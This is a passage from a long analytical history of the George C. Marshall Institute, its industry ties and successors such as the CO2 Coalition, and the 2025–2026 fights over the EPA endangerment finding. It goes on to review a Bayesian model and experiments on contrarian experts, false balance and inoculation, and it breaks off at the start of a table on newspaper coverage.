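
By 1998 the institute was working directly with the oil industry. Jeffrey Salmon, its executive director, was one of about a dozen people who drafted a communications plan at the American Petroleum Institute that spring, a few months after countries had agreed the Kyoto Protocol. The group included staff of Exxon and Chevron. They defined victory as average citizens recognising the uncertainties in climate science and those uncertainties becoming conventional wisdom. They proposed to recruit and train five independent scientists who had not been prominent in the debate.

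Climate science had real uncertainties, and explaining them is legitimate, but Salmon and the others behind the plan had decided what the public should believe before choosing the scientists who would say it. They wanted new scientists whom the public would trust, and whose usefulness would depend on seeming independent of the people who had trained them. The plan was only a draft, so it is better evidence of what the group intended than of what anyone carried out. It was also written nine years after the first climate report, so it cannot show why the founders wrote that report.

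Matthew Crawford, who had a doctorate in political thought from the University of Chicago, became the institute's executive director in September 2001. University of Chicago Magazine's *The philosopher-mechanic* describes the position as high-paying. He left after five months and later ran a motorcycle repair shop. He said the institute was "fonder of some facts than others". In his 2009 book *Shop Class as Soulcraft*, he wrote that it put "a scientific cover on positions arrived at otherwise", and that part of his job was to make arguments about global warming that matched the positions of the oil companies that funded it.

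Crawford is a good witness because he saw the work from the inside and gave up a large salary. But he was writing a book about how repairing machines can be more honest than office work, and the story suited his argument. He also arrived after Nierenberg had died, when Seitz was ninety. His account is strong evidence of how the institute worked in 2001, but we can infer little from it about what the founders had believed twelve years earlier.

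William O'Keefe, the institute's chief executive, defended it in The Washington Times in 2007. "We have never said that global warming isn't real," he said, and no self-respecting think tank would take money "to support preconceived notions". The first claim is roughly correct for the founders' reports, which disputed how much of the warming came from greenhouse gases and how large it would become. With the second, he was denying bribery, but a donor has no need to bribe an organisation that already shares its views. O'Keefe had been a senior executive of the American Petroleum Institute and had chaired the Global Climate Coalition, so although he may well have believed what he said, he was not an impartial judge of the institute's independence.

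### Seitz and the tobacco company

Before the institute existed, Seitz was the principal scientific adviser to a medical research programme run by the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds, according to SourceWatch's *Frederick Seitz*. He helped the company give away $45 million in the 1970s and 1980s, according to Lambert's blog post *Fred Seitz, the $45 million man* (2006). Lambert quotes a Vanity Fair article by Mark Hertsgaard in which Seitz, interviewed at the age of 94, said, "They didn't want us looking at the health effects of cigarette smoking."

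The programme paid for real science. One recipient was Stanley Prusiner, who won a Nobel Prize in 1997 for discovering prions, the misfolded proteins that cause some brain diseases. But the tobacco industry cited its multi-million-dollar research spending in newspaper advertisements as proof of its good intentions. Good work on other diseases helped the industry make that case, and the scientists who did it did not have to say anything false about smoking.

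The National Association of Scholars, a conservative academic group, attacked the comparison between tobacco and climate in *Merchants of Smear*, its review of the 2014 film version of *Merchants of Doubt*. The review called the link "tenuous" and said it rested almost entirely on analogy. This is a fair objection to the film's cutting between tobacco executives and climate sceptics, since two groups can both say "there is no consensus" when only one of them is wrong.

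In Seitz's case, though, the link to tobacco is direct. In a 1994 paper for the institute, he wrote that there was "no good scientific evidence" that secondhand smoke was truly dangerous under normal circumstances. A little over a year earlier, the Environmental Protection Agency had concluded that it caused lung cancer and killed about 3,000 American non-smokers a year. Seitz was a solid-state physicist with no research record on the subject, and a tobacco company had paid him for years. He may have been sincere, but readers had good reason to consult other experts, and those experts disagreed with him.

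### Could they simply have believed it?

There is good evidence that the founders' doubts about climate change were sincere, at least at first. Nierenberg's caution in 1983 was ordinary for a senior scientist. Jastrow and Baliunas did real research on sun-like stars, and the atmospheric scientist Richard Lindzen endorsed the 1989 report. The founders' defenders have also complained that Oreskes and Conway attack dead men who cannot reply. One defender, whose text a user reposted in *OT*, a 2015 internet discussion, objected that their book questions the character of three accomplished scientists on the basis of "faulty logic". That is unfair as a general description, because the book draws on extensive archival research, but Maher, who admired the book, had a similar doubt about its treatment of motive.

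The strongest reason to think that more than scientific doubt motivated the founders is that they kept giving the same advice as their arguments changed. They cited the sun's influence in 1989, the failures of climate models in 1991 and satellite measurements in 1992, and each time they concluded that governments should wait. Scientists are entitled to find new arguments, but if the founders' advice had depended on the evidence, it would probably have changed a little as the evidence changed.

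Someone who follows this pattern can be entirely sincere and still be an unreliable guide. Oreskes and Conway accept that everyone, "scientists included", more readily believes evidence that fits their view of the world. Jastrow had made the same point about the UCS's satellite calculations.

### When a motive matters

A speaker's motive does not determine whether a claim is true. Jastrow badly wanted SDI to succeed, but he was right that the UCS had counted far too many satellites. Minze Stuiver did not need to know who funded the founders to find that they had shifted their carbon-14 dates by mistake.

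Unlike Stuiver, the White House staff who heard Nierenberg's briefing could not check carbon-14 dates, so they had to rely partly on Nierenberg's judgement of which evidence mattered. A motive can distort that judgement even when every statement is accurate, as with the founders' cropped version of Hansen's graph. An official who knew that Nierenberg opposed carbon taxes would have had good reason to ask someone with different politics what the briefing had left out.

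The same knowledge can make some statements more believable. Jastrow conceded that no missile shield could be perfect, and Edward Teller said that an enemy could destroy lasers in space. Each admission hurt the speaker's own cause, so a listener could trust it more than anything else he said about SDI.

The same test should apply to the other side. Mark Carey, a historian in the roundtable by Hamblin and colleagues, complained that *Merchants of Doubt* describes the pressures on the doubters but hardly mentions those on mainstream scientists, who depend on grants and on agencies that answer to politicians. Climate researchers have a reason to describe their subject as important. But they also compete with one another, and a scientist can build a career by showing that a famous result is wrong. The institute's authors did not face that kind of check from their colleagues.

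It is often easier to find out how people respond to evidence than why they hold a view. Commenting on Lahsen's announcement of her paper, in Pielke (2008), *New Paper on Climate Contrarians by Myanna Lahsen*, Jonathan Gilligan recalled a test that Harvey Brooks had proposed in the 1980s, which was to ask each side what evidence would convince it that it was wrong. Under this test, scientists can settle the dispute if the two sides can agree on a standard of proof; otherwise, it is really about politics. Another reader, who admitted that his conditions looked ridiculous, replied that he would accept climate models once weather models could predict rain, wind and sunshine for every place on Earth, hour by hour, with 95 per cent accuracy for ten years.

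The founders had set a much more reasonable standard in 1989, when they said that better computers would provide the basis for a sound decision within three to five years. Models began to match observations better shortly after that period, and Seitz responded by attacking how the IPCC had edited its chapter.

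## How did the institute end, and who took up its work?

The Marshall Institute closed in September 2015, seven years after the last of its founders died. Nierenberg died in 2000, and Jastrow and Seitz died within a month of each other in 2008. By 2015 the chairman was William Happer, an emeritus professor of physics at Princeton, and William O'Keefe was still chief executive.

### Losing the defence donors

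In its final year, which ended in October 2015, the institute took in about $310,000 and spent about $1.09 million. *Think tank that cast doubt on climate change science* (Vaidyanathan, 2015) reports that the institute was already losing money in its 2014 tax filing, with revenue of $319,092 and spending of nearly half a million dollars. Spending then roughly doubled, so some of the final year's total may have been the cost of closing down.

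Happer told Vaidyanathan that the institute had lost its other supporters because of its climate work. "Many foundations that would normally have supported defense would not do it," he said, because they associated the Marshall name with climate. Fossil fuel companies had also stopped giving after years of bad publicity. Greenpeace counted $865,000 from ExxonMobil up to at least 2011, which suggests that the company's grants continued after 2008, when other accounts say they ended. No foundation confirmed Happer's explanation, but he is believable here because he was blaming the work he cared about most.

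That summer the board gave up the subject the institute was founded to defend. It handed the institute's defence and space research to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a large Washington think tank, and laid off its national security researchers. CSIS announced a "Marshall Program on Science and National Security" in October, according to DeSmog's *George C. Marshall Institute (GMI)*. It also took over Missile Threat, the website the institute had run since 2012 to argue for missile defence. CSIS refused the climate programme, which the institute kept and Happer called "the hardest part of the problem".

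### From uncertain to beneficial

The climate work continued at the CO2 Coalition, which Happer and O'Keefe headed from its start in August 2015. In a court filing, the CO2 Coalition (2026) names its founders as Happer; Roger Cohen, a physicist who had worked for Exxon; and Rodney Nichols, a former head of the New York Academy of Sciences. DeSmog's *Will Happer Rebrands George C. Marshall Institute As CO2 Coalition* (2016) counted 18 people in the new group. Fifteen of them had signed a letter that Happer organised in support of a congressman's investigation of government climate scientists.

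John Clauser, who shared the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics for experiments on quantum entanglement, joined the coalition's board in 2023. Like Seitz, he brought credibility he had earned in another field.

In its first four years the coalition received more than $1 million from conservative foundations and energy industry officials. SourceWatch's *CO2 Coalition* lists $232,409 from foundations of the Koch family, who own a large oil and chemicals business, and $420,000 from the Claude R. Lambe foundation. The donors may have given some of this money to the Marshall Institute, so it is a poor guide to the coalition's own income.

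In 2015 Greenpeace activists, posing as consultants to a Middle Eastern energy company, asked Happer to write a report on the benefits of carbon dioxide. According to Vaidyanathan, he suggested that they pay by donating to the coalition. He added that the coal company Peabody had funded it in return for his testimony at a Minnesota hearing on the social cost of carbon, the estimated damage from each extra tonne. When the activists asked to keep their supposed client anonymous, he recommended sending the money through DonorsTrust, a conservative charity.

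Happer said the testimony was his own opinion and that he did not care what Peabody thought. This is plausible, since he had held similar views for years. But his advice about DonorsTrust would have kept readers from finding out who had paid for the report, so they could not have judged how much that mattered.

The institute's founders had argued that governments should wait to limit emissions because the evidence was too uncertain, but the coalition argues that more carbon dioxide is a benefit, which would mean governments should never limit it. In 2021 the coalition told the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, that there was no climate crisis and no evidence that there would be one. Two years later the National Science Teaching Association ejected the coalition's booth from its annual convention. The coalition had been handing out a children's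 comic about carbon dioxide and plants, although its contract required it to follow the association's position on climate change.

The claim about benefits is harder to refute with temperature measurements, because a person can accept that the Earth is warming and still think the change worthwhile. But it needs more evidence than doubt about a forecast, which a critic can raise by finding one serious weakness. Anyone who calls carbon dioxide beneficial on balance has to add up its effects on harvests, heat, disease, water supplies and sea level. The claim also conflicts with the argument that the evidence is too uncertain to establish harm, since that evidence would also be too uncertain to establish a net benefit.

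The EPA weighed these gains and harms in 2009. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) reports that the agency thought farming might gain in the near term, though this was uncertain, but expected long-term harm to food production. The agency accepted that carbon dioxide helps American forests grow, but concluded that pests, disease and extreme weather would more than offset the gain.

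The coalition did not invent its claim, which the Oregon Petition had already made in 1998.

### A White House review that never began

In September 2018, Happer joined the staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president on defence and foreign policy. He wanted a panel to re-examine the conclusion of military and intelligence agencies that climate change threatened national security. The press learned of the plan from leaked documents, although SourceWatch writes that the Trump administration announced in February 2019 that he would lead a presidential committee. Trump never signed an order to create the committee. Dozens of retired military and intelligence officials objected publicly, and some of Trump's advisers opposed the idea privately. Happer left the White House in September 2019.

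Unlike the institute's founders, he had a government post and a president who agreed with him, but he still could not get an official review started.

### Five scientists at the Energy Department

In 2025 Chris Wright, the energy secretary in Trump's second administration, recruited five scientists for a Climate Working Group: John Christy and Roy Spencer of the University of Alabama in Huntsville, the climatologist Judith Curry, the physicist Steven Koonin and the economist Ross McKitrick. Harvard's environmental and energy law programme quotes their task as "a critical assessment of the conventional narrative on climate change".

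Their report, *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*, came out in July. The five accepted that carbon dioxide warms the Earth. Sharing the institute's doubts about climate models, they argued that many exaggerate the warming. They also argued that most kinds of extreme weather in the United States show no long-term trend, and that the economic damage might be smaller than most people believed. They added that carbon dioxide was making the planet greener, which was part of the coalition's case for its benefits. They thought the IPCC had played down the sun's influence, which the institute had stressed in 1989, and that cuts in American emissions would affect the climate too little to detect.

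More than 85 climate scientists, led by Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University and Robert Kopp of Rutgers, responded on 2 September with a joint review of over 400 pages. They examined the report chapter by chapter and concluded that it misrepresented published research and selected data to suit its argument. The number of reviewers is weak evidence that they were right, because they had volunteered, as the signers of the Oregon Petition had. The review is useful because it names specific passages and papers that readers can look up.

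The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather made a complaint similar to the one about the founders' cropped graph. He said the working group had taken a single figure from the supplement to one of his papers and used it to cast doubt on climate models. The paper had found that past models predicted the warming well.

In a general reply to their critics, the five authors said that they had worked to a short deadline, had never meant to write a comprehensive assessment and had invited comments. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that they left things out, but a weaker one to Hausfather, who objected to something they had included.

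The National Academies published a study on 17 September. They had begun it on their own initiative in August, after the EPA proposed to repeal its main finding on greenhouse gases, and they paid for it themselves. The committee concluded that the 2009 finding had been accurate and that later research had strengthened the case for it. This was also counter-mobilization, since the academies were responding to a report that was already influencing policy. But their committee reached the same result as many earlier assessments, including those by scientists not involved in the dispute, while the working group's main support came from its own five members.

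### The UCS goes to court

The UCS, whose report on missile defence had provoked Jastrow into founding the institute, sued the Energy Department on 12 August 2025 together with the Environmental Defense Fund. They relied on the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires outside groups that advise the government to hold open meetings, keep public records and represent a fair balance of views. The department argued that the law did not apply to the working group.

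According to Harvard EELP, a federal court in Massachusetts rejected that argument on 17 September but declined to issue an emergency order because the two groups had not shown irreparable harm. In December the court told the department to release the working group's records, and the department did so in January. On 30 January 2026 the court declared that the department had broken the rules on meetings, records and balance. The department had disbanded the working group by then.

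The judgment confirms that Wright had not assembled a balanced panel, but it was about procedure and does not show that any sentence in the report is false. The records also gave the report's opponents new material. According to Bloomberg Law's *Green Group Moves to Quash Upcoming Endangerment Rule* (2026), the Environmental Defense Fund used the records to ask the EPA to withdraw its proposed repeal.

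### What came from the institute

The CO2 Coalition is the institute's direct successor on climate, because the same chairman and chief executive continued the same programme. In September 2025 Happer also sent the EPA a comment, written with Richard Lindzen, supporting the repeal. Lindzen had endorsed the institute's 1989 report and later sat on its science advisory board.

The coalition also kept many of the institute's methods. It recruits eminent scientists from outside climate research, organises letters, and speaks to officials and the public more than to other specialists. It has added lawsuits and material for schools.

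The Energy Department's working group had looser ties to the institute. McKitrick had written for the institute. Christy and Spencer produced the satellite temperature record that Jastrow and Robinson had relied on. Koonin had chaired the Jason defence panel, as had Happer, and Nierenberg before them. This shows that contrarians on climate have often come from the same small circle of government advisers, but many other members of Jason were not contrarians. Wright chose the five scientists, and there is no sign that the institute's former staff or the coalition arranged the selection.

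The working group's report resembled the institute's first climate report. In each case, a few well-qualified authors wrote their own assessment, bypassed the usual outside review and gave it to officials who were deciding on policy. But almost anyone who wanted to challenge an official consensus quickly would do the same, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the working group copied the institute. Unlike the institute's founders, the working group invited public comments, which gave its critics a formal way to reply.

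Both organisations invoked fairness rules when the other side had the platform, but this too is only a resemblance. The institute invoked the Fairness Doctrine against a UCS programme in 1986, and the UCS used a different rule on balance against a panel of contrarians in 2025.

### The repeal and the courts

The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to regulate a pollutant from new vehicles if the agency's head judges that it may endanger public health or welfare, a judgement called an endangerment finding. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under the act. The EPA issued an endangerment finding for them in 2009, relying on assessments by the IPCC, the academies' National Research Council and the government's own climate research programme.

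In its August 2025 proposal to repeal the finding, the EPA cited the working group's report and argued, among other things, that the science was too uncertain. In the final rule, issued on 12 February 2026, it argued mainly that Congress had never given it power to set vehicle standards to protect the global climate, and that such standards were futile because they made no material difference. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agency supplied no technical support document for the repeal. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026) quotes a July motion in which the challengers say the EPA "purported to eschew reliance" on the working group's report.

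The report therefore helped to launch the repeal but is not its stated legal basis. This helps the EPA. Hopkins (2026) explains that an agency may reverse a policy but must give a reasoned explanation, and the EPA would have found it hard to defend a report that the academies had contradicted and that came from a committee a court had found to be unlawfully run.

The CO2 Coalition asked in March to join the case on the EPA's side. In its motion it says that some of its members own farms where carbon dioxide, including gas from vehicles, helps the grass that their cattle eat. This sits awkwardly with the EPA's claim that vehicle standards make no material difference. The agency estimates that the repeal will add 8.3 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases between 2027 and 2055. About 7.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equal one part per million of the atmosphere, and roughly half of what people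 emit stays there, so:

8.3 ÷ 7.8 × ½ ≈ 0.5 parts per million

The air now contains roughly 430 parts per million. The extra half a part per million would warm the Earth by less than a hundredth of a degree, as the EPA's argument implies, but farmers couldn't detect its effect on the grass either. The motion also mentions higher concentrations close to the vehicles, though exhaust disperses quickly.

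The EPA's futility argument has a weakness too, because nearly every source of emissions looks negligible when considered alone. In 2009 the agency calculated that American vehicles had produced about 4 per cent of the world's greenhouse gases in 2005. Only four countries, including the United States itself, had emitted more.

Health and environmental groups challenged the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington on 18 February, the day the EPA formally published it. Earthjustice, which represents some of them, lists a UCS press contact in its announcement. Massachusetts and more than twenty other states followed in March. The repeal took effect on 20 April (Jones 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Clean Air Act Tests*).

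The court has moved slowly. According to Menton's *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (2026), on 22 April it declined to set a timetable for the main arguments until it had dealt with preliminary motions. In May a group of young people asked it to suspend the repeal while the case continued. In late July most of the challengers asked for a 30-day pause because the EPA had based its futility argument on new modelling that the public could not comment on. Menton, a blogger who supports the repeal, suspects the challengers want to delay the case until a new president takes office in 2029. They may well welcome delay, but their complaint about the modelling could still be correct.

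*GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones, 2026) reports that the case was still pending on 19 November 2026. *Eliminating the Foundation* (Harvard EELP, 2026) predicts that it will reach the Supreme Court. If the courts reject the repeal because the EPA gave inadequate reasons, the agency can try again with better ones. If the courts agree that the Clean Air Act gives the EPA no power over greenhouse gases, no future administration will be able to use the act to limit them unless Congress changes the law, whatever scientists conclude about the climate.

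## Do opposing experts cancel each other out in people's minds?

The Marshall Institute and its successors won over few climate specialists, but they spoke mainly to officials, journalists and voters, who could not check the science. A rival body can influence such an audience without winning the argument, because people who give both bodies equal weight may end up as unsure as they were before either spoke. Probability theory can be used to work out when a sensible listener would react this way, and psychologists have run experiments to see how people actually react.

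### A model of two experts

Imagine a listener who thinks a danger is as likely to be real as not, so her odds are 1 to 1. An expert body that she trusts then issues a warning. Suppose such a body is right four times out of five. It warns in 80 per cent of cases where the danger is real, and in 20 per cent of cases where it is not. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, she multiplies her odds by the ratio of the two:

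1/1 × 0.8/0.2 = 4/1

Odds of 4 to 1 are a probability of 80 per cent. An equally reliable rival, working independently, then announces that there is no danger. It would do so in 20 per cent of cases where the danger is real and 80 per cent of cases where it is not. She is therefore right to multiply her odds by 0.2/0.8, which returns them to 1 to 1, or 50 per cent, so the two bodies have cancelled each other out.

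But if the rival would have denied the danger whatever the facts, its denial is equally likely in both cases, so she multiplies her odds by 1 and stays at 80 per cent. The same is true if the rival sincerely believes there is no danger and no evidence could persuade it otherwise.

Usually she will be unsure which kind of rival she is hearing. If q is the probability that its answer was fixed in advance, she should multiply her odds by:

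[q + 0.2(1 − q)] / [q + 0.8(1 − q)]

If q is one half, this comes to 2/3 and she ends at about 73 per cent. So even a moderate suspicion shrinks the rival's effect from 30 percentage points to about 7.

### Why each side attacks the other's independence

The listener can have the same doubts about the body that warned her. Her conclusion then depends on whom she believes to be following the evidence:

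| Who follows the evidence, in her opinion | Her probability that the danger is real |
|---|---|
| Both bodies | 50% |
| Only the body that warned | 80% |
| Only the rival | 20% |
| Neither | 50% |

Each side can gain more by discrediting the other than by repeating its own claim. Worden and Garwin argued about who had picked the reviewers of a report on missile defence, and Seitz accused the IPCC of corrupting peer review. A reader who believed Seitz could dismiss the IPCC's chapter without considering the temperature records. The institute's critics used the same kind of argument when they pointed to its money from ExxonMobil.

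This kind of attack also works against an honest organisation. Suppose the danger is real and the organisation's warning followed the evidence, but an opponent convinces the listener that it would say anything to keep its research grants. Her confidence that the danger is real drops from 80 to 50 per cent, or to 20 if she still trusts the rival. She could protect herself by checking whether the organisation has ever given an answer that its supporters disliked. The American Physical Society's 1987 study is easier to trust by this test because it found the SDI's lasers far from ready but did not conclude that a shield was unattainable.

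If she ends up distrusting everyone, she is back at 50 per cent. That may suit an organisation that wants the government to wait, as the institute's founders did, but it does not help one that wants the government to act.

A rival can also lower a listener's confidence most where the evidence is strongest. A listener who would have been 99 per cent sure falls to 50 per cent if she hears a rival she trusts equally. That is a drop of 49 points, compared with 30 for a listener who would have been 80 per cent sure.

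In a field with many experts, however, she should count all of them rather than weigh one against one. If ten independent bodies warned her and one equally reliable body disagreed, the odds that the warning was right would be about 262,000 to 1 (4⁹ to 1). Real experts share data and methods, so the true odds would be much lower, but a count of the whole field should still be better evidence than one quotation from each side.

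### Two quotations and a headcount

*False balance* means giving two positions equal space when the evidence or the experts are strongly on one side. Journalists can try to avoid it by quoting both sides and saying how many experts support each. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) tested whether those numbers are enough to keep people from misjudging the consensus.

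In one experiment, 393 Americans saw how a panel of leading economists had voted on one of four statements. According to one of these, a carbon tax would reduce emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars. Of the economists, 93 per cent agreed, 5 per cent were uncertain and 2 per cent disagreed. Some participants also read one comment from each side, and Koehler told them how he had chosen the two. Everyone then judged how far the economists agreed. One question, for example, asked for the chance that two economists picked at random would share an opinion. The table of votes is enough to work this out:

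0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02² ≈ 87 per cent

The comments should therefore have made no difference. But on the two statements where the economists strongly agreed, people who read the comments saw less agreement and were less likely to think there was enough to guide government policy. On the other two statements, where the economists were divided, the comments had little effect. The distortion was modest, accounting for roughly 2 or 3 per cent of the variation in people's answers.

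Koehler found the same pattern in three experiments with film reviews, each with 184 to 281 people. Participants saw how many critics had liked each of ten films and estimated its overall score. Those who also read the best and the worst review distinguished less sharply between acclaimed and mediocre films. The effect was 0.29 and 0.35 standard deviations in the first two experiments. It rose to 0.59 in the third, where participants had to rate each review and so could not skip it. In that experiment, those who read the reviews also thought that critics disagreed more in general, by about one standard deviation. A newspaper that regularly pairs opposing experts might similarly make readers think that experts rarely agree about anything.

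One possible explanation is that people overlook how the evidence they see was selected. In an older experiment, people who saw an interview with a sadistic prison guard thought worse of guards in general, even when they knew he was unusually cruel. A reader who makes this mistake treats two hand-picked economists as a random sample. Koehler also suggests that people who see two opposing positions may assume experts are fairly evenly split, or that any conflict may make people less confident. His experiments were not designed to show which explanation is right.

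### How much should one dissenter count?

*Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (Aklin and Urpelainen, 2014) reports a survey experiment that varied how confident scientists appeared to be. Even modest dissent lowered support for environmental policy. Unlike Koehler's participants, these respondents may have been reasoning correctly, since honest dissent is evidence and should slightly reduce a listener's confidence. Their reaction still gives opponents of a policy a good reason to find a few dissenting scientists.

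Dissent from someone without relevant knowledge should count for much less than dissent from an expert. In three experiments on climate change, Imundo and Rapp (2021) tested whether people treat it that way. People who read the views of a *contrarian*, someone who publicly rejects a consensus, thought that climate experts agreed less, even when they also read the majority view. The contrarian's expertise made no difference. This looks like an error, because a person who knows little about the climate cannot tell us much about what specialists think.

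*The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) reports newer experiments in which the contrarian's expertise did matter. The researchers ran the same test on 105 Australian psychology students, 110 people of 22 nationalities and 105 other Australians. Each participant read 16 short news articles in which a scientist reported a finding and a contrarian, often another professor, called it debatable. The researchers varied whether the contrarian worked in the right field and whether the contrarian had a vested interest, such as a job with a maker of weight-loss pills.

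In all three groups, people believed the finding more if the critic came from another field, by between 0.3 and 0.65 points on a scale from 0 to 10. This does not necessarily contradict Imundo and Rapp, who found that expertise made no difference to how much people thought experts agreed. Van Antwerpen and colleagues tested whether people believed the claim itself. Seitz, a solid-state physicist writing about the climate, resembled the less persuasive kind of critic, but he had led the National Academy of Sciences, which none of the fictional professors had done.

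A critic's vested interest had a weaker effect. The students believed the finding slightly more when the critic had one (6.1 against 5.7). The other two groups did not, even though the third group trusted such a critic one point less.

This fits poorly with the model, in which a listener who distrusts the rival moves back towards the original warning. These readers seem to have thought less of the critic but still given weight to the objection. If people do the same in real disputes, exposing the institute's donors may have hurt its reputation without restoring confidence in the research it had attacked.

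The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Participants overlooked vested interests more often than missing expertise, and some of the interests were mild, such as a commitment to a competing theory. The findings in the articles were also obscure and politically neutral; one was that the northern black swift flies higher on moonlit nights. Because every article included a critic, the experiments could not measure how much the objection itself reduced belief.

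### Can a warning protect people?

The simplest remedy is to tell people where most experts stand. In Imundo and Rapp's experiments, people gave contrarians less weight when they were told the broader consensus, according to Northwestern University. Koehler's participants had exact figures and the comments still influenced them, so such statements probably reduce the problem without removing it.

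A second remedy is to warn people before they encounter a misleading message. Psychologists call this inoculation because they expect a weak dose of the message, together with a rebuttal, to build resistance. In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2017) tested this approach against the Oregon Petition. They had first asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans to judge six misleading statements about the climate. The most familiar and most convincing was that scientists had reached no consensus. The petition offered 31,000 signatures as evidence for that claim.

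The researchers then recruited 2,167 people online and asked them what percentage of climate scientists agreed that humans were causing climate change. The average guess was about 72 per cent. They asked again after showing people different combinations of messages.

| What people saw | Change in their estimate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A word puzzle | +0.4 |
| A pie chart saying that 97 per cent agree | +19.7 |
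| The petition's text | −9.0 |
| The chart, then the petition | −0.5 |
| The chart, a general warning, then the petition | +6.5 |
| The chart, a general and a detailed warning, then the petition | +12.7 |

The chart and the petition almost exactly cancelled each other out. If their separate effects had added up, people's estimates would still have risen by about 11 points. The petition lowered estimates by only 9 points on its own but by about 20 after the chart, perhaps because an estimate of 90 per cent can fall further than one of 72.

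A general warning preserved a third of the chart's effect, and adding a detailed warning raised this to almost two-thirds. The general warning said that "some politically motivated groups use misleading tactics" to make scientists seem divided, and repeated that climate scientists hardly disagreed. The detailed warning mentioned the petition's fake names and said that fewer than 1 per cent of signers had a background in climate science.

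The success of the general warning is slightly worrying. The warning questioned the motives of unnamed groups and offered no new evidence about the climate. An industry group could use nearly the same words against a sound scientific warning, and the experiment gives no reason to think those words would work less well there.

van der Linden and colleagues also removed everything that identified the petition's source. Their participants therefore never saw Seitz's letter or his title as a former academy president, which may have made the real packet more persuasive than the experimental version.

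*Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* reports a similar result for falsely balanced news coverage. The coverage affected people's estimate of the consensus more than their other views, and either a consensus message or a warning could undo that effect. The warning also lowered trust in contrarian scientists. But among strong supporters of free markets, the consensus message lowered trust in both contrarians and climate scientists. This moved them towards the last row of the model's table, where the listener believes neither side.

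Spampatti, Hahnel and colleagues (2023) set a much harder test in *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*. They gave most of their 6,816 participants one of six short warnings. One stressed the scientific consensus, another stressed the trustworthiness of IPCC scientists, and a third asked people to consider whether each message was accurate. Participants then read twenty real tweets attacking climate science or policy.

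Without a warning, the tweets made people feel less positive about climate action, by a third of a standard deviation, and slightly less sure that the climate was changing. The warnings gave almost no protection, though the request to think about accuracy helped people tell true statements from false ones afterwards. For five of the six warnings, people who had received the warning still felt more positive after the first tweet alone than those who had received none, but Spampatti and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so it is weaker evidence.

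The two experiments may have had different results because the most successful warning about the Oregon Petition rebutted the specific text that people read next, while the later warnings were general and had to counter twenty different claims. Anyone who followed the climate dispute in the 1990s would have encountered far more than twenty such claims.

### Answering the contrarian

Scientists can also reply to a contrarian directly, though some worry that a public debate makes a fringe view look respectable. Six online experiments with 1,773 people in Germany and the United States compared replying with staying away. Participants heard or read an interview with someone who rejected the scientific evidence on vaccination (five experiments) or climate change (one). A defender of the evidence then gave the facts, exposed a misleading technique, did both, or did not appear.

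The interview did the most harm when nobody answered it. Giving the facts and exposing the technique each reduced the damage by between 0.2 and 0.33 standard deviations, and doing both was not clearly better than doing one. One such technique is to demand that a vaccine be 100 per cent safe, which no medical product can be. The replies did not backfire, even among American conservatives, whom the interview had influenced most.

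These results support Santer's decision to answer Seitz in *The Wall Street Journal*. But the participants heard the reply straight after the attack, whereas the Journal's readers waited thirteen days for it and may not have seen both. The experiments also compared what happened when scientists replied and when they stayed silent after the contrarian had secured an audience. They did not test whether scientists should accept an invitation to a debate that would not take place without them.

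### From a percentage to a policy

Most of these experiments measured what people thought about experts, but the rival organisations were trying to influence policy. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) measured both. They recruited 10,527 people online and told some of them that 97 per cent of climate scientists agreed that humans were changing the climate. On average, participants had thought the figure was about 85 per cent.

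With no rival message present, a single statement of the consensus raised people's too-low estimates of it by 0.47 standard deviations, so a typical person who read the statement gave a higher figure than about two-thirds of those who had not. Belief in climate change and in its human causes rose by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, and worry by 0.05. The effect on support for public action was 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero.

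A longer version of the message, which added that 88 per cent of experts considered climate change a crisis, did no better. Većkalov and colleagues suggest that people may have found 88 per cent too low to be convincing, which would fit Aklin and Urpelainen's finding about modest dissent. But participants had already guessed about 84 per cent, so most of them had little to learn from the figure.

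The message worked slightly better on right-leaning people and on those who distrusted climate scientists, mainly because their first estimates had been lower. In the Oregon Petition experiment, party mattered more once people saw conflicting claims. After reading both the chart and the petition, Republicans lowered their estimates by 8 points, while Democrats and independents hardly changed theirs. With the detailed warning, Republicans finished about 11 points higher, almost the same as Democrats. A single session cannot show how long the effect lasts among people who regularly hear their own party's leaders take the other side. Van der Linden and colleagues also did not measure how quickly the warning wore off.

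The samples are another weakness, because online volunteers are not a cross-section of any country. In the 27-country test, more than two-thirds of participants had a university degree, and only nine people took part in Lebanon. Most of the studies recorded answers on a scale a few minutes after people had read a short text, and none tracked how participants later voted.

Spampatti and colleagues came closest to measuring real behaviour, using a task in which each page a participant completed accurately paid for a tree. Participants who had read the twenty tweets completed fewer pages, and none of the six warnings clearly prevented this.

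All these experiments tested members of the public, who had only the researchers' messages to rely on. The institute also briefed White House officials, who could ask for a second opinion, as Sununu did in 1989 when he telephoned the climate modeller Warren Washington.

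## Did the rival experts change news coverage and policy?

Laboratory experiments show that pairing opposing experts can mislead readers, but they do not show how often newspapers did this or whether politicians acted on what they heard. To investigate these questions, researchers have counted news stories, congressional witnesses and poll answers. The counts are good evidence of how visible the climate contrarians became, but weaker evidence of the effects of that visibility.

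### Balance in the newspapers

In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) sampled news stories about global warming from 1988 to 2002 in four leading American newspapers: the Wall Street Journal, the Los Angeles Times, the New York Times and the Washington Post. They took every sixth story and left out opinion pieces. Of the 636 stories sampled, 340 discussed whether people were causing the warming.

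| How the story treated the cause of the warming | Share of the 340 stories |
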